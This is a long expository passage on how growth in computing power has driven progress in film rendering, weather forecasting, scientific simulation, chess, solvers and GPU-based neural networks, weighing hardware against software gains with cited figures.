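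The clearest figures come from *Coco*, whose city of the dead had about eight million lights. The old version of RenderMan never finished a test frame. A new lighting method took 1,000 hours a frame and still produced a noisy image. Pixar's engineers then made the program ignore lights that could not affect a shot and simplify distant ones, which cut the time to 450 hours, then 125, then 75. The artists cut it to 50 by changing how they lit the shots. Together, these changes made rendering 20 times faster within one production, a larger gain than four doublings of chip speed would bring.

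New software and new hardware contributed about equally to faster rendering on *Toy Story 5*. According to Pixar's figures in AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026), RenderMan XPU running only on CPUs, the general-purpose processors of a render farm, rendered one sequence up to twice as fast as the old version. With GPUs added, it was up to four times as fast as the old version.

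The best evidence that computing power was necessary is the long delay before studios used path tracing widely. Kajiya published it in 1986, but Pixar's first film made entirely with it was *Finding Dory*, 30 years later. Pixar's *The Evolution of RenderMan* gives slow computers as the reason for not tracing every ray earlier. This evidence is fairly convincing, but memory also grew and sampling improved over the same 30 years, and *Physically Based Rendering* calls Veach's gains in efficiency critical.

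Image quality has no agreed scale, so nobody can say how much a doubling of computing power improves it. Researchers can measure how far a noisy image is from a finished version of the same scene, but not whether *Coco* looks better than *Toy Story*, or by how much. Viewers may also care more about the design than the lighting. The evidence that computing power caused the progress is therefore weaker for images than for weather forecasts, which can be checked against the weather that follows.

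### Neural networks that draw pixels and frames

Real-time ray tracing reached consumer graphics cards in 2018 with Nvidia's RTX line. RTX chips have separate circuits for finding where rays hit surfaces. In 1980, Whitted had suggested giving that task its own processors because it took most of the rendering time.

Even with these circuits, a game can trace only a few rays per pixel. Most games therefore still rasterize the visible surfaces and trace rays only for effects such as reflections and shadows. These effects start out very noisy, since one sample per pixel gives 32 times the error of 1,024 samples. A denoiser removes most of the noise by combining each pixel with its neighbors and with earlier frames. Many denoisers are neural networks trained on pairs of noisy and clean images. Denoisers save a great deal of computation, but they estimate the missing detail and can blur it or get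 it wrong.

Game developers now use neural networks to produce most of what some players see. In upscaling, the GPU renders a small image and a network enlarges it, using earlier frames to recover detail. In frame generation, a network creates whole frames between the rendered ones. Nvidia's DLSS 4, released in January 2025, can add three generated frames for each rendered one. If the GPU also renders at half the width and half the height, it renders a quarter of the pixels in a quarter of the frames, and the networks generate the other 15 of every 16 pixels. DLSS 4.5, from 2026, can add five frames for each rendered one, which raises the networks' share to 23 of every 24 pixels.

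These ratios make frame rate a poor measure of computing power and of how responsive a game feels. A game that renders 40 frames a second and displays 240 looks smoother, but it still responds to the player only about 40 times a second. It also responds slightly late, because the graphics card must hold each rendered frame until it has shown the generated frames that come before it.

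## How more computing power produces better simulations

A simulation calculates how a physical system changes over time. Weather forecasting is the best-documented case, because forecasters have run and checked simulations every day for decades.

### What a finer grid costs

Most simulations of air, water or heat use a grid. The program

1. divides the space into cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind,
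2. uses the equations of physics and the differences between neighboring cells to work out how fast each number is changing,
3. multiplies each rate by a short time step and adds the result to the old number, and
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the end of the period.

Suppose a wind of u meters per second blows across cells that are Δx meters wide. During a time step of Δt seconds, air from the upwind cell, at temperature Tᵤ, replaces some of the air in a cell at temperature T:

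new T = T − (u × Δt / Δx) × (T − Tᵤ)

With a wind of 10 m/s, cells 10 km wide and a step of 100 seconds, the first bracket equals 0.1. A cell at 12°C beside an upwind cell at 10°C therefore cools to 11.8°C. With a step of 2,000 seconds the bracket equals 2 and the cell drops to 8°C, colder than either cell was. Errors of this kind grow at every step until the numbers are useless. To avoid them, the program needs a step so short that nothing crosses more than one cell at a time:

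Δt ≤ Δx / c

where c is the speed of the fastest wave or wind in the simulation. This is the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition, and it makes fine grids expensive. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells. The time step must halve too, so the program takes twice as many steps and does 16 times as much work. Sixteen is four doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, halving the spacing takes eight years. A single doubling shrinks the spacing by only 16%.

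Weather models take a little less computation to refine. The atmosphere is thin compared with its width, so modelers choose the number of vertical layers separately. Halving only the horizontal spacing takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much computation, counting the shorter time step.

### From hand calculation to ENIAC

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson published this approach to forecasting in 1922, long before any machine could carry it out. *Our Stories*, a history from the US weather agency NOAA, says early attempts to calculate a six-hour forecast by hand for two points took at least six weeks. Richardson's result was so wrong that nobody tried again until 1948.

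Early weather forecasting by computer was limited by the equations as well as by slow arithmetic. The full equations allow fast gravity waves, which are ripples in the air like those on water, and these require a very short time step. The equations also need a property of the wind that observations could not supply accurately. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) explains how the meteorologist Jule Charney simplified the equations to remove the gravity waves. The simplest version, which treats the atmosphere as a single layer, let the program take one-hour steps.

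In 1950, Charney and four colleagues spent 33 days and nights running this version on ENIAC, a US Army computer. Their grid had 19 × 16 points, up to 736 km apart. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours, much of it spent handling punched cards. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had started the project, estimated that the same calculations would have taken one person five years by hand.

The four forecasts were of mixed quality. Lynch reran them with modern reconstructions of the 1949 weather. In three of the four, assuming no change would have given a smaller typical error, though the difference was slight in two of those. Three of the forecasts clearly beat that assumption at predicting pressure gradients, which matter more for the weather. Each forecast took about 30 milliseconds on Lynch's laptop.

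More complicated models did not immediately produce better forecasts. The first multilayer models that weather services used performed poorly, so forecasters went back to single-layer models and used them for almost a decade.

### How the European centre used its computing power

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began in 1975 with rented time on a CDC 6600 computer, which would have taken 12 days to produce a 10-day forecast. The centre's Cray-1A cut the time to five hours, according to ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting*.

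According to ECMWF (2019), the first operational forecast, on 1 August 1979, used cells 210 km wide and 15 vertical layers, and the Cray-1A sustained 50 million FLOP/s on the forecast model. The whole forecast therefore needed about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which a single H100 at its peak 32-bit speed could do in about 13 milliseconds.

In March 2016 the cells shrank to 9 km (Hólm, Forbes and colleagues, 2016, *New model cycle brings higher resolution*). The spacing had halved four and a half times in under 37 years, or about once every eight years. This matches the eight years derived above only by coincidence, because ECMWF's computing power doubled faster than every two years, and halving only the horizontal spacing takes 8 times as much computing, not 16. ECMWF could have halved the spacing every five years if it had used all its new computing power for that.

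The table compares the computation the finer grid requires with the computing power ECMWF gained. According to Flickr's *Cray XC40 Ventus at ECMWF*, the 2016 machines sustained about 320 trillion FLOP/s, 6.4 million times as much as the Cray-1A.

| Change between 1979 and 2016 | Factor |
|---|---|
| More cells in each layer (210 km to 9 km) | 544× |
| Shorter time steps, if they shrank with the cells | 23× |
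| More layers (15 to 137) | 9× |
| Everything else | 55× |
| Total growth in sustained computing power | 6.4 million× |

The time-step factor is probably too high, because ECMWF adopted methods that remain stable with longer steps than the basic condition allows. This left more computing power for other things.

Much of the remaining computing power went to ensembles, which ECMWF introduced in 1992. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, with small random changes to the model's physics. If 40 of 50 forecasts show rain, the chance of rain is about 80%. Lopez and Rodwell point out in *Forty years of medium-range forecasting* that the single forecast of 1979 gave no indication of its uncertainty. In 2016 the ensemble used 18 km cells, so each of its forecasts needed roughly an eighth as much computation as the main forecast, and all 50 together needed about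 six times as much. ECMWF now runs 51 forecasts with 9 km cells.

Better starting states for weather forecasts also required computing power. Since about 1997, ECMWF has used a method that repeatedly adjusts the starting state until a short simulation agrees with observations made over several hours. Satellites now supply millions of these observations.

The rest of the added computing power went into simulating more physics. The early model held the sea temperature constant, while the current one simulates oceans, sea ice, waves and soil. It also has better formulas for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as thunderstorms. Some of the improvement in forecasts came from better science rather than a finer grid. In its history of the model, ECMWF calls the new treatment of rising moist air, from 2006 to 2008, a significant breakthrough in predictive skill.

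Peak speeds exaggerate the progress. From the Cray-1A to ECMWF's 2022 machine, peak speed rose 167 million-fold but sustained speed rose 28 million-fold, because the newer machine runs at only 5% of its peak speed, compared with 31% for the Cray-1A.

### Forecast skill and the limit set by chaos

ECMWF's weather forecasts were skillful up to three days ahead when the centre began and nearly seven days ahead four decades later, according to *Forty years of advancing global numerical weather prediction*. Each extra day took about a decade and came with a roughly 50-fold increase in computing power, though satellites and better formulas also improved the forecasts. Researchers have regressed forecast error on computing power to try to measure the link more closely.

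The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow roughly exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for

t = d × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Halving the starting error therefore adds only d days, however good the forecast already is.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that forecasts have a limit that this formula leaves out, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Each refinement of the grid removes errors from smaller features, where they return sooner, so it gains less time than the last. If halving the grid spacing once added a day, the next halving half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, all the halvings together would add no more than two days. Estimates of the limit for day-to-day weather are usually around two weeks. Ensembles show how close a particular forecast is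 to this limit, but they don't remove it.

### Where more processors help less

Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of individual atoms, for example in a protein surrounded by water. At each step, the program computes the forces on every atom and moves each one slightly. Atoms vibrate so fast that one step can cover only about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Proteins often take microseconds or milliseconds to fold, and simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps.

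The program can share the atoms among many processors, but it can't begin a step until the previous one has finished. The processors must also exchange data at every step, which takes time however fast they calculate. If this exchange made each step take at least 10 microseconds (an illustrative figure), simulating one millisecond would take at least 58 days, no matter how many processors were used.

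Weather models must also compute their time steps in order. But when modelers halve the grid spacing in all three dimensions, they get 8 times as many cells, which more processors can share, and only twice as many steps. Simulating the same protein for longer adds only steps, which must run one after another. More processors still help biologists simulate larger molecules or run many short simulations at once.

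D. E. Shaw Research built special-purpose computers, named Anton, to compute each simulation step faster. By 2010, Anton had simulated a millisecond of a small protein's motion. For this kind of problem, the time per step matters more than total FLOP/s.

### Nuclear weapons and the largest machines

Nuclear-weapons programs bought many of the early supercomputers. Von Neumann had worked on simulations of nuclear explosions before he suggested using ENIAC to predict the weather, according to *The first numerical weather prediction on ENIAC* (2011). The first CDC 7600, the world's fastest computer in 1969, went to the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California and ran weapons-design programs until 1985, according to the research page *CDC 7600*. The first Cray-1 was at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory before ECMWF used it to prepare its forecasts.

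The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and came to rely on simulation to check its weapons. The country's fastest supercomputer, El Capitan, belongs to the nuclear-security agency's laboratory at Livermore, as TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) records.

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Five machines on the November 2026 list reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or one exaFLOP/s. The speeds and power figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

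| Machine | Country | Speed (exaFLOP/s) | Power (megawatts) | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 29.7 | 61 |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.0 | 15.8 | 63 |

Many simulations run far below these speeds because they need more data from memory for each calculation. On HPCG, a second test that more closely resembles these simulations, LineShine reaches 0.022 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is 1% of its speed in the main ranking.

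Growth in supercomputer speed has slowed sharply. The combined speed of the 500 machines on the Top500 list rose 4.4% in six months, a rate at which it would double in about eight years. Only 27 systems were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. The list's organizers said in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) that growth had shifted to AI data centers, whose owners are buying up chips and memory. Even some new scientific machines are built largely for AI. Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has a speed of 0.317 exaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic but 20 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

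### Weather models that learn from data

In the early 2020s, Huawei, Google DeepMind and Nvidia trained neural networks on past weather records to forecast the weather. The networks became serious competitors to physical models, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). ECMWF put its own network, AIFS, into full operation in February 2025.

AIFS takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in gives a 10-day forecast in 40 steps. Because the network doesn't solve the physical equations, it can take much longer steps than a physical model. AIFS also uses a coarser grid, with cells about 28 km wide and 13 vertical levels.

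Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, report that training AIFS took about three days on a European supercomputer. The trained model produces a 10-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. In tests on the weather of 2023, for forecasts several days ahead, AIFS could predict 12 to 24 hours further ahead than the physical model with the same accuracy. At a rate of one day of forecast range per decade, physical models would need five to ten years to improve that much.

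AIFS is weaker on heavy rain. It predicts more than 10 mm too rarely, partly because it is trained to minimize squared error. Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, and each is equally likely to get it. A forecast of 10 mm for both always has a total squared error of 10² + 10² = 200. A forecast of 20 mm for one town and none for the other has an error of 0 half the time and 20² + 20² = 800 the other half, for an average of 400. The network therefore learns to predict moderate rain for both towns, even though one will get heavy rain and the other none.

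Learned ensembles largely avoid this problem because their training rewards a realistic range of outcomes. The usual measure of error is the members' average distance from what happened, minus half their average distance from each other. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) used it to compare a small ensemble with larger ones. Training Sonny-ENS took the equivalent of 2.7 days on one A40, a cheaper Nvidia GPU. It produces 51 forecasts of 15 days each in 69 seconds on one A40.

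| Learned ensemble | Training, in days of work for one chip | Lower average error, against Sonny-ENS |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM ENS | 1,280 (Google TPU v5e) | Sonny-ENS, by 2.4% |
| FGN | 490 (Google TPU) | FGN, by 6.3% |
| GenCast | 160 (Google TPU v5) | GenCast, by 2.8% |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 45 (Nvidia V100) | About equal |

Although days of training are not directly comparable because the chips differ in speed, FGN and GenCast each used more than 100 times as much training compute as Sonny-ENS. Their advantage in accuracy is small for that much extra compute. But Cheon scored every model on a coarse 1.5-degree grid, which hides the finer detail that the larger models produce. Size did help within Cheon's own design, where a version with less than a third as many adjustable numbers had a 5.2% larger error.

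Sonny-ENS also had a lower error than ECMWF's physical ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of weather variable and forecast length, and its average error was 8.3% lower over the first ten days. The comparison somewhat favors Sonny-ENS because it started from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which was also used to judge the forecasts. The physical ensemble started from the data available at the time. When Cheon started Sonny-ENS from data available at the time, its error rose by 9% to 14% on the first day, but the effect almost vanished after day ten.

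Even the weather models that take the most compute to train use far less than the largest language models. Cheon lists 896 H100-days for ECMWF's learned ensemble. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the compute used in the largest AI training runs.

These figures leave out the simulations that produced the training data. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining past observations with a physical model, which fills in the parts of the globe that the observations don't cover. ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, and each daily AIFS forecast starts from an analysis made partly with the physical model. The learned models' results therefore depend in part on ECMWF's physical model.

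Some researchers now combine the two kinds of model. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a system that pulls the largest weather patterns in ECMWF's physical model toward those that a version of AIFS predicts, while the physical model computes the finer detail. ECMWF thinks learned models are unlikely to replace physical ones entirely in the foreseeable future. It expects physical models to be used less for daily forecasts and more for detailed simulations that can train the next learned models.

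## Measured gains from computing power in five fields

Performance and computing power have risen together for decades in several fields. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how closely performance followed computing power in weather prediction, oil exploration, protein folding, chess and Go. They measured computing power by the machines' capacity. Most earlier studies had used spending on computers, which is a poor measure because a dollar buys more computing each year.

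### The data and the results

For each field, they fitted a straight line,

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

in which b is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
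| Weather, three days ahead | Error in temperature | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that succeed | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the real shape, 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |

Elo ratings predict results between players. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. An advantage of 242 points gives an expected score of 80%.

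The weather data pair NOAA's forecasts of daily high and low temperatures with the total capacity of the agency's computers. The gain was about the same for forecasts four to seven days ahead, at 0.30°F to 0.36°F, but computing power explained less of the variation (73% for day seven).

Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and use supercomputers to turn the echoes into a map of the rock. The oil data cover BP's offshore wells in unexplored areas, where these maps are the main guide. Protein-folding programs predict the three-dimensional shape that a chainlike molecule will take, and a regular contest scores them against laboratory measurements. Few contestants report how much computing they used. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and found usable figures for five systems.

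### Exponential growth in, steady gains out

By these estimates, each further performance gain of the same size takes ten times as much computing power as the last. Performance improved steadily only because computing power grew exponentially.

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If each player has 10 moves to consider at every turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10⁴ positions, and each extra move of lookahead multiplies that number by 10. If each extra move also adds about the same number of Elo points, ratings rise in line with the logarithm of computing power.

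The estimates can be checked by multiplying them by the annual growth in computing power and comparing the results with actual progress. The computing power of chess programs grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so at 242 points per order of magnitude, ratings should have risen by 34 points a year. They rose by 37.6. NOAA's computing power grew by 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, so at 0.33°F per order of magnitude, three-day forecast errors should have fallen by 0.059°F a year, or 2.7°F from 1972 to 2017. They fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

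The agreement confirms that the fitted lines describe the data well, but it doesn't show what caused the trend. When computing power follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart, the two slopes multiply to roughly the observed trend whatever its cause.

Whether gains are linear also depends on the scale used to measure them. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning (the expected score divided by the opponent's) by ten. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about four. Degrees of temperature error and successful wells are more natural units, so the finding of linear gains means more for weather and oil than for the two games.

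### Whether computing power was the cause

Any two rising trends correlate, so a stricter test is whether performance rose more when computing power rose more. Thompson and colleagues ran this test in an appendix, and most of the effects shrank.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase, from levels | Gain per tenfold increase, from changes | Variation explained by changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points | 93 points (not significant) | 3% |
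| Go | 246 points | 209 points | 24% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33°F | 0.21°F | 37% |
| Weather, five days ahead | 0.33°F | 0.10°F (not significant) | 8% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points | 22 percentage points | 18% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 7.5 points | 95% |

"Not significant" means that chance could produce an effect this large more than 5% of the time. For weather, only the results for three-day forecasts are significant. The researchers point out that the test is harsh because it requires an immediate effect, while programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Data errors also matter more for changes than for levels. Even so, shared trends account for much of the size of the R² values in the first table.

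The protein result looks strong in both tables, but it is based on five systems and the four changes between them. Two of the five are versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network, and the computing power figure for the first version is a guess from a similar program.

The oil result is the weakest. Thompson and colleagues set out to study four companies, but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its success rate jumped implausibly between 0% and 100%. For BP, they first removed a downward trend of 14 percentage points a year, because they reasoned that drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites. The 85% is therefore a share of what remained after that adjustment. BP's computing power also grew so steadily that the passage of time accounts for 94% of its variation, which makes the effect of computing power very hard to separate from the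 effect of harder drilling. Together, the estimates also imply a fall in BP's success rate that seems implausible. Its computing power grew by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, which at 43 points per order of magnitude would add about 10 points a year. With 14 points lost to harder drilling, the success rate should have fallen by about 4 points a year, or 80 points in two decades.

Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on two other arguments for causation. First, people in these fields run controlled tests. Before NOAA buys a computer twice as fast, it can run a forecast for twice the usual time on the old one and see whether the result improves. These tests form part of the case for funding. Second, owners have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ever larger machines, which they would hardly have done if the machines made no difference. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson added that forecasts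 improved abruptly when NOAA installed new computers.

The controlled tests are good evidence that more computing power improves forecasts, since nothing else changes. The spending argument is weaker because buyers can be wrong. It also fits chess poorly. The cost of the leading chess machines peaked with IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997, then fell while ratings kept rising.

Neither argument supports the claim that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the progress. A controlled test measures what extra computing power does for one program, whereas the fitted lines compare different programs. The share attributed to computing power therefore includes any improvement in software that arrived alongside it. The researchers partly accept this, and write that their figures implicitly include the algorithm changes needed to use the larger machines.

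The paper's appendix suggests how much smaller the gain can be when only computing time increases. The group behind Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project, gave one program more computing time and changed nothing else. The text describes gains of 3% to 8% for each tenfold increase, but the coefficients in the table are 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. For the hardest proteins, the kind used in the main analysis, the gain was 0.3 points, compared with 6.7 across the five systems. If Rosetta is at all typical, most of the improvement from one system to the next came from new methods, though those methods may have needed the larger computers.

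### Old programs on new computers

Another way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. Christiano proposed this for chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), to distinguish three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

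Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used 480 specialized chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a blogger called hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, and estimated that it would match Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke moved the date to 1997 after replacing general processor ratings with measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on old machines. Home computers running programs from their own time didn't play that well until about 2006, so the better software was equivalent to nearly ten years of hardware progress.

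The same experiment shows that a single program gains less from each further increase in computing power. Cutting Stockfish 8 from 68,000 positions per move to 4,300 lowered its rating by 899 Elo points. Cutting it from 17.5 million to 1.1 million, also a factor of 16, lowered the rating by only 97. That is about 750 points per tenfold change at the low end and 80 at the high end. The historical line of 242 points joins many different programs, and it probably stayed fairly straight because programmers kept writing new ones that made better use of faster machines.

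In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a leading chess program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern processor. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. Rebel's rating was 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium computer and about 2,689 on the modern one, a gain of 274 points from roughly 200 times as much computing power. Stockfish was rated another 941 points higher on the modern machine. By this measure, hardware accounts for 23% of the progress and software for 77%.

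The shares due to hardware and software depend on the period. Between 2013 and 2021, hardware accounted for 30% to 50% of Stockfish's gain, depending on the rating list. The shares also depend on what counts as software. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, and the computing power that trained the network counts here as better software.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested all four combinations of old and new solvers and computers on a different task. A SAT solver searches for values of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true, a problem that arises, for example, in checking chip designs. The researchers gave each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas the best solver of each generation solved.

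| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver (1996–2003) | 73 | 93 |
| Best new solver (2016–2019) | 106 | 195 |

New software alone added 33 solved formulas, and new hardware alone added 20. Together they added 122, so 69 of those gains required both. No percentage split between hardware and software can describe this properly, because the new solvers gain far more from faster hardware than the old ones do. Any single figure for the share of progress due to computing power has the same problem.

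### Solvers and textbook algorithms

A linear program is a problem in which costs and limits are simple sums, such as finding the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a set of nutritional limits. Mixed-integer programs are much harder because some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline flies. Both are common in industry, and researchers have kept unusually good records of how fast software solves them.

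*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares old and new solvers on the same modern computer. The new ones were about 9 times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs. Faster hardware added a further factor of about 20 in both cases, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000.

The factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations could solve. Of 240 problems in a standard collection, the old solvers failed on 149 even with a day on a modern machine, while the new ones took 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues argue that the greatest progress has been on problems the old solvers couldn't solve, and that it came from better algorithms. They also warn that the results could overstate progress, because developers tune their solvers on these same collections.

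The hardware factor is low partly because the solvers ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. Twentyfold in two decades is about 16% a year, close to the slow growth of ordinary processors and far below that of GPUs. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used GPUs in 2020. GPUs suit dense blocks of numbers better than the mostly empty tables in these problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers have begun to use them.

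Hardware contributed more in earlier comparisons. A study cited by Koch and colleagues found that machines and algorithms each sped up the solving of linear programs by a factor of about 1,000 between 1987 and 2001. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes speedup factors of 780,000 for mixed-integer software from 1991 to 2015 and 570,000 for hardware from 1993 to 2015. The hardware figure is so large that it is probably for supercomputers.

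Solvers may be an unusually favorable case for algorithms. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) surveys 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, where a family is all the methods that solve one problem. For each family, it compares the number of steps that the first and the best methods need for an input of size n.

One of the problems is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method adds up every possible run, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982, researchers had found a method that goes through the list once, in about n steps. This is a millionfold improvement for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillionfold improvement for a list of a million. The survey results show that better algorithms generally help most with large inputs.

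| Size of input | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Nearly half the families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because a new method made an impractical calculation feasible. The comparison uses ordinary processors, so algorithms would look worse against GPUs. On the other hand, Sherry and Thompson counted only methods that give exact answers in fewer steps, leaving out approximate methods and ways of spreading work over many processors, which are central to rendering, weather models and neural networks.

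Many of the textbook problems have little room left for this kind of progress. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, cite a finding that 64% of the surveyed algorithms are already optimal, meaning that no exact method can have a step count that grows more slowly with n. In their own survey, they found that memory requirements had improved in only about 20% of families. For problems that have reached the limit, further speed has to come from faster or more parallel hardware, from reducing the constant factors that these surveys ignore, or from accepting approximate answers.

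## How graphics chips became machine-learning chips

Neural networks gained more from parallel hardware than most programs did, and for years they ran on chips designed for video games.

### Why one chip suits both jobs

To light a matte surface, a GPU calculates how directly the surface faces the lamp at each pixel. It stores the direction the surface faces and the direction to the lamp as lists of three numbers, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. The steps are the same for every pixel, and no pixel's calculation depends on another's result.

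A neural-network layer does the same arithmetic with longer lists. Each unit in the layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and adds the products. (It then usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero.) When the network processes several examples together, the layer's work becomes a matrix multiplication. Here, a layer of two units with three inputs processes two examples:

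```
weights       inputs      outputs
1  2  0       2  1         4  1
3  1  2   ×   1  0    =   15  9
              4  3
```

Each row of weights belongs to one unit, and each column of inputs is one example. The second unit's output for the first example is 3×2 + 1×1 + 2×4 = 15. The four outputs take 12 multiplications and 8 additions. In practice a chip starts each sum at zero and adds every product to it, so the usual count is 12 of each, or 24 operations:

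FLOP = 2 × units × inputs × examples

A layer with 4,096 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4.3 billion FLOP to process 128 examples. Thousands of cores can work on its 524,288 outputs in parallel. The chip also uses each weight 128 times and each input 4,096 times, so it can do a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory.

### From disguised graphics to CUDA

GPUs became programmable in steps. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) dates the first programmable stage to 1999, when Nvidia gave programmers limited control over how a chip mixed colors. In 2002 ATI's Radeon 9700 brought floating-point arithmetic to the shaders that color each pixel.

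Researchers could now use the chips for other work, as long as they presented it as drawing. They

1. stored their numbers as a texture, an image that a GPU normally wraps around an object,
2. wrote the calculation as a shader,
3. told the GPU to draw a rectangle with one pixel for each answer, so that it ran the shader once per pixel, and
4. read the finished picture as a table of numbers, or used it as the texture for the next step.

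In matrix multiplication, for example, the shader at each pixel computed one entry of the product. The method was awkward because a shader could read any part of a texture but write only to its own pixel, and the chips lacked integer and 64-bit arithmetic. Owens and colleagues note that such projects often needed experts in both graphics and the problem at hand.

Graphics chips (GPUs) offered high speed at a low price. An ATI card that cost roughly $380 in 2006 reached 240 billion FLOP/s in a test, while a fast dual-core Intel processor had a theoretical peak of 25.6 billion. GPUs were also improving faster, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 a year on the usual graphics measures, compared with about 1.4 for ordinary processors (CPUs).

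Nvidia announced a programming system called CUDA in 2006 and released it in 2007. With CUDA, programmers no longer had to present their calculations to the GPU as graphics operations. A programmer writes a function in a version of the C language, and the GPU runs it in thousands of parallel threads. The threads can write anywhere in the card's memory, and groups of them share a small, very fast memory. CUDA ran on ordinary gaming cards, so a student with a gaming computer could use it.

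Scientists adopted GPUs before most machine-learning researchers did. Biologists used them to simulate molecules, and Nvidia added 64-bit arithmetic to its GPUs in 2008. In November 2010 the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-1A, which used 7,168 Nvidia GPUs, became the fastest in the world.

### Neural networks on gaming cards

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained networks on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, with the largest gains on the largest networks. It processed a million examples with a network of 45 million weights in about 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day.

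They worked largely on keeping the cores busy. Moving numbers between the computer's main memory and the card took longer than the arithmetic, so they kept all the weights on the card and sent the examples in large batches. They estimated that a single multiplication of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that time spent on arithmetic. The true share must have been higher, because doing the multiplication's 2 billion operations in 0.1 milliseconds would require about 20 times the card's peak speed.

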